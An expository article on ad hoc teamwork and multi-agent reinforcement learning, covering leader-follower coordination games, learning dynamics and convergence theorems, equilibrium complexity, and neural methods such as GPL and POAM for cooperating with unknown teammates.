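The example has 8 points and 16 arrows, but only (a0, b0, c0) and (a1, b0, c0) remain after the first step. Staying at a1 loses 12 per round and staying at a0 loses 15, so the leader should play a1.

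In another of Agmon and Stone's examples, with slightly different payoffs, the same algorithm leads the team to 20. C gains by moving to c1 alone, because (a0, b0, c1) yields 10 instead of 5. The leader switches to a1 in the same round, which gives 14. B then moves to b1, expecting 20, and C has no reason to move back. The team reaches its best joint action in two steps because one follower's move is worthwhile on its own and makes the other's worthwhile too.

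The running time is polynomial in the number of joint actions, so it still grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions per agent, the graph has 625 arrows for a team of three and about 49 million for a team of ten. The payoff table has an entry for every joint action, so just writing down a ten-agent game takes millions of numbers.

### Followers with longer memories

A follower may remember several rounds and choose the action that would have earned most, on average, against what the others did in them. This can bring the best joint action within reach. Agmon and Stone give an example with these payoffs, again starting at (a0, b0, c0):

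| | a0, c0 | a0, c1 | a1, c0 | a1, c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| b1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

C moves to c1, expecting 18 instead of 8. Suppose the leader switches to a1 in the same round, so the team earns only 4. B now prefers b1, which would earn 20 if C stayed at c1. But if C remembers only the last round, it returns to c0 just as B moves to b1, because it expects 10 from c0 instead of 4. If C remembers two rounds, it stays at c1, which would have averaged 11 over those rounds, compared with 9 for c0. B also prefers b1 when it looks back two rounds, and the team earns 20 from then on.

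Longer memory can also prevent a team from reaching the best joint action. In a game where each follower has three actions, followers with a one-round memory move together to their second actions, which give a payoff of 7 under the leader's better action, and then to their third, which give 14. Followers with a two-round memory try their second actions once and go back to their first. They repeat this every three rounds, with payoffs of 11, 11 and 7.

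The graph also gets larger, because it has a point for each history the followers might remember. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the memory, even in a pair. On a 1 GHz laptop, Stone and colleagues' program could solve a game with 60 actions per agent in under 30 seconds when the follower remembered one round. When the follower remembered five rounds, the largest game the program could solve in that time had four actions per agent.

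Agmon and Stone wanted to calculate the length of the longest route the leader might need, so that they could ignore any longer ones. They proved that this calculation is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it exists only if P = NP. Their proof encodes the known hard problem of deciding whether a path through a network of n places can visit each place exactly once. The leader's actions stand for places, and if the leader repeats an action, the follower responds with a "trap" action that delays the team.

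This theorem already applies to a pair, so it does not show a change between two agents and three. Its statement covers any memory of two or more rounds, but the follower in the proof remembers n rounds, so its memory grows with the size of the problem. If the memory is fixed at two rounds, the graph has only polynomially many points and the original method is still efficient.

Later hardness results also concern two players. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) proved that planning optimally against a certain kind of learner is hard when the players' payoffs may differ, and listed larger groups as a direction for future work. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) extended the result to learners that change their behaviour slowly. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*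 (2026) also proved hardness for general payoffs, but gave positive guarantees for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A team whose members share one payoff is a special case of the general setting and could be easier.

### When more leaders help

In the example where the team was stuck at 8, it can earn 20 if the designer controls both B and C, leaving A as the only follower. B and C play b1 and c1, and A responds with a1. The same reasoning works in a team of any size with a single follower, because the leaders can all keep playing their parts of the best joint action until the follower responds with its own.

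Adding leaders may not help if the team still has two followers. Agmon and Stone describe a team of four with two leaders and two followers. If every combination of the leaders' actions gives the followers a payoff table in which both prefer to keep their current actions, the second leader makes no difference. Whether a team is guaranteed a route to its best outcome therefore depends on the number of followers. A team of ten with nine coordinated leaders and one follower always has such a route, but a team of three with one leader and two followers may not.

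A larger flock takes longer to lead, but the followers do not block one another as they do in the payoff tables. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork for Leading a Flock* (Genter, Agmon and Stone, 2013), each follower turns to the average direction of all the agents it can see, including itself. When m followers share a position and direction and can see k leaders, the leaders can turn them by up to about 180 × k/(m + k) degrees per step. One leader can turn a single follower by almost 90 degrees and nine followers by 18. A second leader raises the limit for nine followers to about 33 degrees. If it stays in view, a single leader needs one step to turn one follower by 80 degrees and five steps to turn nine.

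### What the trap depends on

Agmon and Stone's followers always choose the best response to the last round, never experiment, and all move at once. If B and C took turns instead, they would stop swapping places between 4 and 6, since whichever moved first would join the other. They would still be stuck at 8, where neither gains by moving first. Followers who sometimes acted at random could leave 8 by chance, and some forms of noisy adaptation do escape poor outcomes this way.

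Randomness can also change what the leader should aim for. Stone and colleagues analysed a single follower who picks a random action in some fraction of rounds, so the leader has to consider the payoffs of all the follower's actions. In one example, the leader should aim for a joint action worth 100 if the follower acts at random 30% of the time. At 40%, the leader should instead choose an action whose best payoff is 99, because that action earns more when the follower chooses at random.

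The trap also requires that the leader has no action that gives the followers a reason to switch. Suppose it had a third action, a2, with a team payoff of 0 if both followers stayed, 1 if one switched and 2 if both did. If the leader played a2 for one round, the team would get 0, but B and C would each see a gain in switching. If the leader returned to a1 as they switched, the team would get 20.

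A large team can be easy to lead if the followers don't affect one another's choices. Suppose the payoff is a sum of parts, each of which depends on the leader and one follower. Each follower's best response then depends only on what the leader does. If the leader plays its part of the best joint action, every follower will respond correctly in the next round, however many there are.

### Leading teammates whose behaviour is uncertain

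A leader may not know whether a teammate is a follower or another leader. In a pair, a wrong guess loses the team points along the way, but the team can always still reach the best joint action. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) proves that a team of three can also still reach it if one teammate is known to be a follower and the leader mistakes the other for a follower too.

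With four agents, the same mistake can permanently lower the team's payoff. In their example, A is the leader, C and D are followers, and B might be either. A should keep playing its first action if B is a leader and switch if B is a follower. If A chooses correctly, the team reaches a payoff of 20. Otherwise, C and D end up alternating between joint actions with payoffs of 1 and 6, an average of 3.5, and nothing A or B does later can stop this. If B is a leader with probability 0.8, A's expected long-run payoff is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7 if it keeps its first action and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 6.8 if it switches.

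Agmon and colleagues call the moment of such a choice a point of no return. Their algorithm, REACT, identifies these points in the graph and picks the action with the best expected long-run payoff. It considers the payoffs along the way only when two choices lead to equally good cycles. It needs a separate graph for each combination of types the uncertain teammates might have. With four possible types, one uncertain teammate requires four graphs and five teammates require 1,024. The number of graphs therefore grows exponentially with the number of uncertain teammates, even though the leader knows exactly how each type behaves.

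A test of REACT used ten million random games with four agents, each with three actions. One teammate could be any of four types: a leader, an ordinary follower, a follower that never used one of its actions, or a follower that always took its second-best response. Across the 40 million combinations of game and type, REACT failed to reach the best available cycle in 29,685 of them. The best fixed assumption about the teammate failed in 37,937.

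Points of no return became rarer in random games as the numbers of agents and actions grew, because the leader could usually steer the team to almost any joint action. Agmon and colleagues also showed how to build a game with such a point for a team of any larger size. They warn that random payoffs may not resemble real tasks, and they have not shown how often a larger team would be trapped in practice.

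### Giving two controlled agents different roles

A team of three is the smallest in which a designer can control more than one agent and still have a stranger to cooperate with. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar et al., 2024) uses a simple game to show why this case needs its own methods. Each of three agents picks 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them picks 1. Every uncontrolled agent picks 1 with probability 1/3, independently of the others. If all three agents choose independently with the same probability, 1/3 is the best choice, and the team wins 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9 of the time.

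Suppose first that the designer controls one agent, which picks 1 with probability q. The team can win in two ways. If the controlled agent picks 0, exactly one of the two strangers must pick 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If the controlled agent picks 1, both strangers must pick 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The team's chance of winning is therefore

(1 − q) × 4/9 + q × 4/9 = 4/9

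for every value of q. Training this agent with two strangers would give it no reason to prefer one policy over another.

Now suppose the designer controls two agents and gives both the same policy. Either exactly one of them picks 1 and the stranger picks 0, or both pick 0 and the stranger picks 1. The chance of winning is

2q(1 − q) × 2/3 + (1 − q)² × 1/3 = (1 − q)(1/3 + q)

The chance of winning is highest at q = 1/3, where it is again 4/9. With two strangers, "always pick 1" was as good as any other policy, so single-agent training could produce it, but two copies of it would never win. Two copies of "always pick 0" would win a third of the time.

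Finally, the designer can give the two agents different roles. One always picks 0 and the other picks 1 with probability r. The team wins with probability

(1 − r) × 1/3 + r × 2/3 = 1/3 + r/3

which reaches 2/3 when r = 1. The team then wins whenever the stranger picks 0. No policy for the two controlled agents can do better, because the stranger's choice is random and its likelier value comes up only two-thirds of the time.

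A more general theorem helps explain why a single agent cannot improve on 4/9. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved it in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, for common-interest games in which interchangeable players all use the same policy. If no small change to the shared policy improves the score, then no player can improve it by changing alone, however large the change. Two players who change in different ways may still do better. The team stuck at 8 also needed two agents to change at once, but those agents were followers whom the leader could not instruct, whereas here the designer controls both.

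Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this setting by dividing a team's value into contributions from every possible subgroup. Subgroups containing only controlled agents account for "internal cooperation", and the rest account for "external teamwork". When the designer controls one agent, the internal part contains only that agent. When the designer controls two agents out of three, it covers three of the seven subgroups, including the pair, whose members can coordinate with each other. In a team of ten with two controlled agents, it covers three of 1,023. The other 1,020 subgroups each include at least one uncontrolled agent, though these counts do not measure how much each subgroup matters.

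The gain from 4/9 to 2/3 comes from the controlled agents agreeing on roles beforehand. They learn nothing about the stranger and do not influence it. Agreed roles also help pairs. In the two-player version, a team can win every time if a designer controls both players, but wins only half the time if both choose independently with the same probability. Wang and colleagues then propose POAM, a learning method that also models the uncontrolled teammates.

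The comparison also assumes that the copied policy ignores previous rounds. If the two controlled agents could recognise each other and see each other's choices, both could follow the same rule of picking at random until their choices differ and then repeating their own. They would take two rounds on average to choose differently, and the team would then win 2/3 of the time. If the stranger were an adaptive follower of the kind Agmon and Stone studied, it would pick 0 after seeing one teammate pick 0 and the other pick 1, and the team would then win every round.

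The benefit of assigning different roles also depends on how many of the players the designer controls. In the ten-player version, where each stranger picks 1 with probability 1/10, two controlled agents with the best shared policy win 38.7% of the time. Giving them different roles raises this only to 43.0%. If the designer controls nine of the ten, one of them can pick 1 while the other eight pick 0, and the team wins 90% of the time.

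In some large teams, giving agents different roles adds little reward. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if they all choose action a, and very slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Any other combination earns nothing. If each robot tried for the larger reward by choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they would succeed only about 39% of the time. Without a way to agree on who takes b, they do best if they all choose a.

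## Theorems about several agents learning at once

In Agmon and Stone's work, the followers adapted by a fixed rule that the leader knew. But often every member of a team is learning, and none knows how the others learn.

A common way to learn from experience is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the payoff of each action a. When it takes action a and receives payoff r, it moves the estimate a fraction λ of the way towards r:

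Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

When an agent learns alone, its estimates converge to the true averages if those averages stay fixed, the agent keeps trying every action, and λ shrinks at a suitable rate. Partners who learn break the first condition, a problem called *non-stationarity*. Suppose a robot earns 10 for going left when its partner also goes left, and nothing otherwise. While the partner goes left 80% of the time, going left is worth 8 on average. If the partner learns to go left only 10% of the time, that value drops to 1, and most of the robot's experience is out of date.

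Experimentation makes the problem worse in larger teams. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that if each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.1, this is 19% in a pair, 41% in a team of five and 65% in a team of ten. One agent's random action can lower everyone's payoff, and the others may then adapt to an action their partner will not repeat.

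An agent that sees its partners' actions could instead estimate the payoff of every joint action, which would separate the effect of their actions from the effect of its own. But seven agents with six actions each have 279,936 joint actions. If each agent estimates only the values of its own actions, the whole team needs 42 estimates.

### Improving one agent at a time

Agents who know the payoffs of a common-interest game can switch actions one at a time, each switch raising the shared payoff, until no agent can raise it further alone. This process always ends at a Nash equilibrium that is *pure*, meaning that no agent chooses at random. It must end because the payoff rises with every switch, so the team never returns to an earlier joint action, and there are only finitely many joint actions.

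The argument works for any number of players. It also works for *potential games*, where players may have different payoffs but, whenever one player switches actions, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The process can be long, however. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) limits the number of steps only by the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the size of the team.

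The end point may also be far from the best outcome. Agmon and Stone's team stays at a payoff of 8 even if the leader becomes a learner too, because the leader would lose by switching back. The gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a team earns 1 if everyone chooses the first action, a million if everyone chooses the second, and nothing otherwise. If everyone starts with the first action, no agent can gain by switching alone.

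If the agents all switch at once, they can also cycle forever, as Agmon and Stone's followers did between 4 and 6. Suppose ten robots are searching a building with two wings, and their payoff is the number of robots in the less crowded wing. They all start in the east wing and earn 0. Each expects to raise the payoff to 1 by moving west, so they all move, earn 0 again, and then all move back for the same reason. If they take turns instead, five robots move, the payoff rises to 5, and no robot has a reason to move again.

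Strangers have no agreed order for taking turns, but they can decide at random whether to move. If each robot that expects to gain by moving does so with probability 1/2, the first round produces an even split about a quarter of the time. Otherwise the robots in the more crowded wing try again, and the team is certain to reach an even split eventually.

### Learning from what partners did before

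In *fictitious play*, each agent counts how often each partner has taken each action. It treats these frequencies as the probabilities of the partner's next action and plays the best response. Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* that this process converges in common-interest games with any number of players. The theorem also covers any game whose best responses are always the same as those of some common-interest game.

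The agents' beliefs converge, but their play can still be poor. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* makes this objection, citing work by Fudenberg and Kreps. Suppose two agents earn 1 when they choose the same side. The first begins as if it had seen its partner go left 1 time and right 1.4 times, and the second begins with the opposite counts. The first therefore goes right and the second goes left. Each adds the other's move to its counts and switches sides, so they miss each other again, and this repeats forever. The recorded frequencies approach one half for each side, which is an equilibrium because neither side is better against a partner who chooses at random. These two agents never match, although two agents who chose at random would match half the time.

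Fictitious play can also be extremely slow. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) constructs an n-player potential game with two actions per player in which fictitious play takes 2^Ω(2^n) rounds to come within 1/2^n of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than 1/2^n by changing strategy alone. The Ω means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to 2^n. If the exponent were exactly 2^n, this would be 256 rounds for three players and about 4.3 billion for five.

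This bound also applies to teams with a shared payoff. If the potential replaces every player's payoff, the payoff differences between each player's own actions stay the same, so everyone makes the same choices as before. The result describes a worst case and requires greater precision as the team grows, so ordinary tasks may be much easier.

*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning speed can depend heavily on the learning rule. An action's *regret* is how much more the agent would have earned so far by always taking that action. Regret matching chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. A variant, regret matching+, also resets negative regrets to zero after every round. In potential games, the variant comes within ε of a Nash equilibrium in a number of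 rounds at most proportional to 1/ε⁴. The original rule can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions, even when there are only two players and both receive the same payoff. The 1/ε⁴ formula omits the effect of the number of players, so it does not show that large teams learn quickly.

Recent theory also covers games whose state changes from step to step. For example, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) studies learners who update at different times and applies its methods to congestion.

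### Where independent and joint-action learners end up

The agents in fictitious play know the payoffs from the start, but *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies agents that have to learn them. *Independent learners* use Q-learning on their own actions and ignore everyone else's. *Joint-action learners* observe what everyone does and estimate the payoff of each joint action. They also count their partners' past actions, as in fictitious play, and use these counts to calculate the expected value of their own actions.

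Both kinds of learner had trouble with the climbing game, which researchers still use as a test, for instance in *QSIM* (2026). Agent A chooses a column and agent B chooses a row:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates each action's average payoff while both agents are still choosing at random. For A, a0 averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, a1 about −7.7 and a2 about 3.7. For B, only b2 has a positive average. The agents therefore start by playing a2 and b2, for a payoff of 5. B then discovers that b1 earns 6 against a2 and switches, after which A discovers that a1 earns 7 against b1 and switches too. They stop there, because reaching the payoff of 11 would require both to switch together, and either would lose 37 by switching alone.

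Joint-action learners record the payoff of 11, but this hardly helps because they still choose actions by their expected value against the partner's past behavior, which is roughly what independent learners estimate directly. In a simpler game without penalties, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners.

Claus and Boutilier state a convergence theorem for both kinds of learner in common-interest games, under four conditions:

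- The learning rate λ shrinks, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite while the sum of its squares is finite.
- Each agent tries every action infinitely often.
- At every step, each action has some chance of being chosen.
- The probability that an agent takes an action other than its current best estimate falls to zero.

The probability that the agents play some pure Nash equilibrium then approaches 1. Claus and Boutilier give an informal argument for the theorem, not a full proof. The equilibrium the agents reach may not be the best one, and Claus and Boutilier warn that the theorem may have little practical value in complicated games. As the agents experiment less often, they take longer to make each move towards a better joint action.

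The best action can look worse as a team grows. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a climbing game for n players with three actions each. The team earns n if everyone chooses a0, nothing if only some do, and n/2 if nobody does. If the partners choose at random, a0 earns n/3^(n−1) on average, and either other action earns (n/2) × (2/3)^(n−1), which is 2^(n−2) times as much. All three actions therefore earn the same on average in a pair, but the other two each earn twice as much as a0 with three players, 8 times as much with five, and 256 times as much with ten.

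Agents can avoid the trap by being optimistic, that is, by valuing each action as if the partner will respond well to it. Claus and Boutilier tried this in a game with two equally good outcomes worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty of 10 if the agents aimed for different good outcomes. Pure optimism did badly because the agents could not settle on the same good outcome. Agents that also weighted each action by how likely the partner was to match it reached a good outcome every time. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) later tested optimistic learners on the climbing game and reports a total score of 275 for them and at most 175 for the others, equivalent to 11 and 7 per round over 25 rounds. In both studies, all the agents in a team learned by the same optimistic rule. A single optimist in the climbing game would keep playing a0 and lose 30 each time its partner played b1.

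### How rare mistakes select a convention

The learners above gradually stop experimenting, so they stay in whichever equilibrium they reach. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young asked what happens if people never quite stop making mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008) summarises Young's model, in which n players meet repeatedly. Each player samples s of the last m plays and chooses a best response to them. The players settle on a convention if s is small enough relative to m and the game is *weakly acyclic*, meaning that from any joint action, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to a stable equilibrium.

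Young then added a small probability that a player makes a mistake and chooses at random. The players eventually leave every convention, but some conventions take more mistakes to leave than others. As mistakes become rarer, the players typically spend almost all their time at one convention, whatever they did at first.

For example, suppose two players earn 2 if both go left, 1 if both go right and nothing otherwise, and each samples ten past moves. A player abandons a convention of going right after seeing at least four moves to the left, but abandons a convention of going left only after seeing at least seven moves to the right. Leaving the better convention therefore takes three more mistakes. If each mistake has a probability of about 1%, leaving it is roughly a million times less likely than leaving the worse one, so the players go left most of the time.

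Mistakes can also lead players to the worse convention, as in the climbing game. Suppose the players are earning 11 and each samples ten past moves. If B plays b1 by mistake three times, A may draw a sample of seven b0s and three b1s, against which a0 earns −1.3 on average and a2 earns 1.8. A then switches to a2, B responds with b1, A responds with a1, and the payoff settles at 7. Three mistakes are therefore enough to move the players from 11 to 7, but moving back takes at least four, because neither player has a reason to play a0 or b0 until it sees its partner do so at least four times in ten. When mistakes are rare enough, the players spend nearly all their time earning 7.

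Leaving a convention can take longer in larger teams. If a convention benefits players only when everyone follows it, no player gains by switching until it has seen every partner make a mistake. In Young's model, selection among conventions takes a very long run of play, so the model is more useful for explaining which conventions a population already has than for predicting what a newly formed team will do.

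### The cost of reaching different kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, possibly at random. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a shared signal selects a joint action, and each player privately learns its own part. No player can gain by deviating from that part, given what it reveals about the others. For example, in Wang and colleagues' game, exactly one of three agents must pick 1. If a signal named one agent at random to do so, the team would win every time.

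A *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires only that no player can gain by deciding, before seeing its recommendation, to ignore the signal and always play something else. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one, so a guarantee of reaching a coarse correlated equilibrium is the weakest of the three.

Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, studied how much information players must exchange to reach an equilibrium if each initially knows only its own payoffs. For n players with two actions each, finding a pure Nash equilibrium, or showing that none exists, can take a number of bits proportional to 2^n, which is 1,024 for ten players and more than a million for twenty.

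The proof divides the players into two groups, each with a secret list of joint actions. Everyone in a group earns 2 when the joint action is on that group's list. Otherwise, two members of the group play a game in which one wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to switch. A joint action is therefore stable only if it is on both lists. Each list can contain any of the 2^n joint actions, and checking whether the lists overlap takes 2^n bits of communication in the worst case.

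Hart and Mansour proved a similar bound for exact Nash equilibria in which players may choose their actions at random. Their methods do not cover approximate equilibria. They also showed that players can reach a correlated equilibrium with communication that grows only polynomially with the number of players and the number of bits needed to write the payoffs. Every player runs the same algorithm and, at each step, announces the payoff it expects from the strategies under consideration. The exponential communication needed to reach a Nash equilibrium therefore does not come simply from the size of the payoff tables.

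The communication required remains exponential, at 2^(n/2) bits for players with four actions, even in games where players who improve their actions one at a time always reach an equilibrium. Common-interest games have this property, but the hard examples are games whose players have different, private payoffs. In a team with one shared payoff that everyone knows, each member can find the best joint action without any messages. If there are several, the members only have to agree on one.

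*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covers players who must learn the payoffs in games with many steps. Most earlier methods estimated a value for each joint action in each state, so the experience they needed grew exponentially with the number of players. In V-learning, each player instead estimates one value per state. It chooses its own actions using a separate rule for each state and step, and each rule performs well however the rewards change. So the player needs to see only the state, its own action and its own reward.

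If every player runs V-learning, they reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with high probability after about

H⁵SA/ε²

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, ε is the permitted error and A is the largest number of actions that any one player has. For ten players with five actions each, A is 5, while the number of joint actions is 9,765,625. The number of players affects the bound only through a logarithm. For a correlated equilibrium, A² replaces A.

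The guarantee applies only to the strategies the players have at the end of training. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and an error of 1 on a maximum total of 10, the formula gives 50 million episodes. The players also need to receive a shared random number before they use what they have learned, so that they all draw on the same stages of their training. Even if they meet these conditions, they may reach a poor outcome, since the joint action that trapped Agmon and Stone's team at 8 satisfies all three definitions of equilibrium.

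### What one learner can guarantee by itself

An ego agent cannot make its partners run V-learning, but some guarantees hold whatever algorithm the partners use. With the *multiplicative weights* rule, an agent chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total that action would have earned so far. According to Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, after T rounds the agent's total payoff falls short of the best single action's by at most √(T log A), where A is its number of actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With five actions and 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about 0.01 per round. This bound holds for any number of partners, whether they are fixed, learning or hostile, as long as the agent finds out after each round what all its actions would have earned.

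The guarantee holds the partners' moves fixed, so it doesn't account for how they would have reacted if the agent had acted differently. In Stone and colleagues' example with one follower, the leader's starting action earns the most against the follower's current action. A leader that kept playing that action would earn 25 every round and have no regret, but it could raise the team's payoff to 40 by switching.

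## Simulations of agents that model several unknown teammates

The regret guarantee for a single learner requires no knowledge of its partners. Other researchers train neural networks to recognise teammates by their behaviour and respond accordingly, and have tested these methods in simulated teams of two to ten agents.

### Adding up values for pairs of agents

*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) studies an ego agent in an open team. It sees the whole state and everyone's past actions, but not its teammates' types. Each teammate keeps the same type for as long as it stays.

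Their method, graph-based policy learning (GPL), summarises each teammate's behaviour in a *type vector*, a fixed-length list of numbers that replaces the designer's list of possible types. A network with a memory updates this vector after every step. A second network uses the vectors to predict the probability of each teammate's next action. A third estimates the joint value Q(s, a), the future reward the ego agent can expect if the team takes joint action a in state s. The same networks process every teammate, so when a new teammate arrives, the ego agent only has to add a vector.

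GPL assumes that the joint value is a sum of terms for individual agents and terms for pairs:

Q(s, a) = Σ_j Q_j(a_j | s) + Σ_(j<k) Q_jk(a_j, a_k | s)

To choose an action, the ego agent needs the average of Q over everything its teammates might do. Without this assumption, it would have to go through every joint action. With it, the average of the sum is the sum of the averages, and each pairwise term depends on only two agents. GPL also predicts each teammate's action separately, so the probability that j takes a_j and k takes a_k is a simple product. The probabilities of everyone else's actions add up to 1 and drop out, which leaves

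Σ_(a_j, a_k) Q_jk(a_j, a_k | s) × q_j(a_j) × q_k(a_k)

where q_j(a_j) is the predicted probability that j takes action a_j. If every agent has five actions, each pair has 25 combinations. A team of five has 10 pairs, so the joint value has 250 pairwise terms and 25 individual ones, compared with 3,125 joint actions. For a team of ten, the figures are 1,175 terms and 9,765,625 joint actions. The number of terms grows only with the square of the team size.

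Suppose the ego agent stands between two heavy boxes. It needs teammate j's help to lift the left box and teammate k's help to lift the right one. The left box is worth 3 and the right box is worth 2. If j goes left with probability 0.5 and k goes right with probability 0.9, the expected reward is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for going left and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for going right. The ego agent can choose the right box without listing the combinations of moves that j and k might make.

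The terms for pairs of teammates do not affect this choice, because they are the same whatever the ego agent does. They matter during training, when they let the ego agent credit other agents with part of a reward. Rahman and colleagues examined this in FortAttack, a game where defenders try to shoot attackers before they reach a fort. GPL's scores correlated strongly (0.85) with the value it gave to a defender shooting an attacker within range. Since one network estimates this value for every defender, the ego agent can learn that shooting is worthwhile from its teammates' successes as well as its own. Ordinary learners had to learn this from their own experience, and trained attackers often shot them first.

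### What the pairwise terms leave out

A sum over pairs cannot represent a reward that depends on three agents' choices at once. Wolfpack, another of the test games, has such rewards. At least two hunters must stand next to a prey to capture it, and each then earns twice the number of hunters in the pack. A hunter that approaches alone loses 0.5. Suppose the ego agent and two teammates are each one step from the prey. If the ego agent moves in, it gets −0.5 alone, 4 with either teammate and 6 with both. If it stays away, it gets nothing. A pairwise sum that matches the rewards for the smaller packs adds 4.5 for each teammate, so it predicts 8.5 for the full pack instead of 6.

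This error is harmless if the ego agent only needs to know that joining is a good idea. In other tasks, the pairwise terms are useless. Suppose three agents each decide whether to press a button, and the team scores 1 if an odd number of them do. Knowing what two agents will do doesn't help predict the score without knowing what the third will do. The best-fitting pairwise sum is 0.5 for all eight joint actions, so the ego agent would have no reason to prefer either choice even if it could predict both teammates perfectly.

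The terms can change with the state, which reduces the problem. If two teammates are already waiting beside a heavy box, the network can learn that the box is worth approaching. The problem is more likely to arise when three or more agents have to make matching choices in the same step. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can lower the ego agent's score for some reward functions, and suggest learning which agents to connect.

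### Teams larger than those in training

Rahman and colleagues trained GPL in teams of up to three agents and tested it in teams of up to five, including the ego agent. In FortAttack, the same limits applied to the attackers. They drew each arriving teammate's type at random from the full set, so the teams were mixed. Training and testing used the same set of types, but the combinations in the larger teams were new.

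These were the average scores in the larger teams:

| Game | GPL | Graph network given the predictions as input | Graph network without predictions | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Wolfpack | 36.4 | 30.9 | 8.9 | 20.6 |
| FortAttack | 14.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 | −3.5 |

A graph network can take in any number of agents and the links between them. The two middle columns show that adding predictions of teammates' actions to the graph network helped a great deal in Wolfpack but made it do slightly worse in foraging. GPL uses the predictions as weights in the formula above, and this calculation is correct for a team of any size if the networks' estimates are correct. The graph network with predictions has to learn how to use them, and what it learns in teams of three may not suit teams of five. In foraging, GPL's lead over the graph network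 without predictions was within the margin of error.

The table averages over team sizes up to five, so it does not show how quickly performance falls as teammates are added. Rahman and colleagues also did not compare GPL with a best response to each team.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) extends GPL to ego agents that see only part of the state. A 2024 paper then grounded the method in cooperative game theory, which studies how groups form and share what they earn. According to Jianhong Wang and colleagues, that paper justifies representing the joint value with a graph and proves that Q-learning converges in open teams. It models the team as a coalitional affinity game, in which an agent's payoff from a group is the sum of its separate ties to the other members. Because these ties are also pairwise, the model does not cover tasks like the one with the buttons.

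### Controlling several members of the team

GPL controls a single agent. Caroline Wang and colleagues introduced N-agent ad hoc teamwork, in which the designer may control several. For example, a warehouse with robots from two companies might need three of them to lift a box. One company's designer then has to prepare for teams with one or two of its own robots.

Let M be the size of the team. At the start of each episode, a sampling procedure X picks the number of controlled agents, N, which is at least 1 and less than M. It then draws N agents from the controlled set C and M − N from the uncontrolled set U. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the controlled agents' policies, the designer's objective is

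max_θ E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ], with the team drawn from X(U, C(θ))

r_t is the team's reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The designer cannot influence X, so the policies must do well on average over the teams X produces. The problem reduces to ordinary ad hoc teamwork when N is always 1, and to ordinary training of a whole team when there are no uncontrolled agents.

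The learning method, POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling), gives each controlled agent an *encoder*, a network with a memory that processes the agent's own observations and actions so far. The encoder produces one vector describing the rest of the team, whereas GPL has a vector for each teammate.

Two *decoders* help to train the encoder. One uses the vector to predict what every other agent currently observes, and the other predicts the probabilities of their actions. The training procedure adjusts the networks to reduce

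‖predicted observations − actual observations‖² − log(probability given to the actual actions)

If the vector omits something important about the teammates, the predictions are poor and the total is higher. Training requires every agent's observations and actions. Once deployed, an agent uses only its encoder and policy, which require only its own observations and actions.

The *policy* chooses actions from the agent's current observation and the vector. During training, a *critic* uses the same information to estimate how much reward to expect, and the policy learns to favour actions that earn more than the critic estimated. The critic learns from the experience of all the agents, including the uncontrolled ones, which start out more skilled, but the policy learns only from the controlled agents because its learning rule needs data from its own recent behaviour.

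All the controlled agents share one set of networks, but each also receives its own index number, so they can take different roles. This worked in the game where exactly one of three agents must pick 1. With two controlled agents, POAM scored 48.9 out of an achievable 50, while two copies of an agent trained alone scored 22.5.

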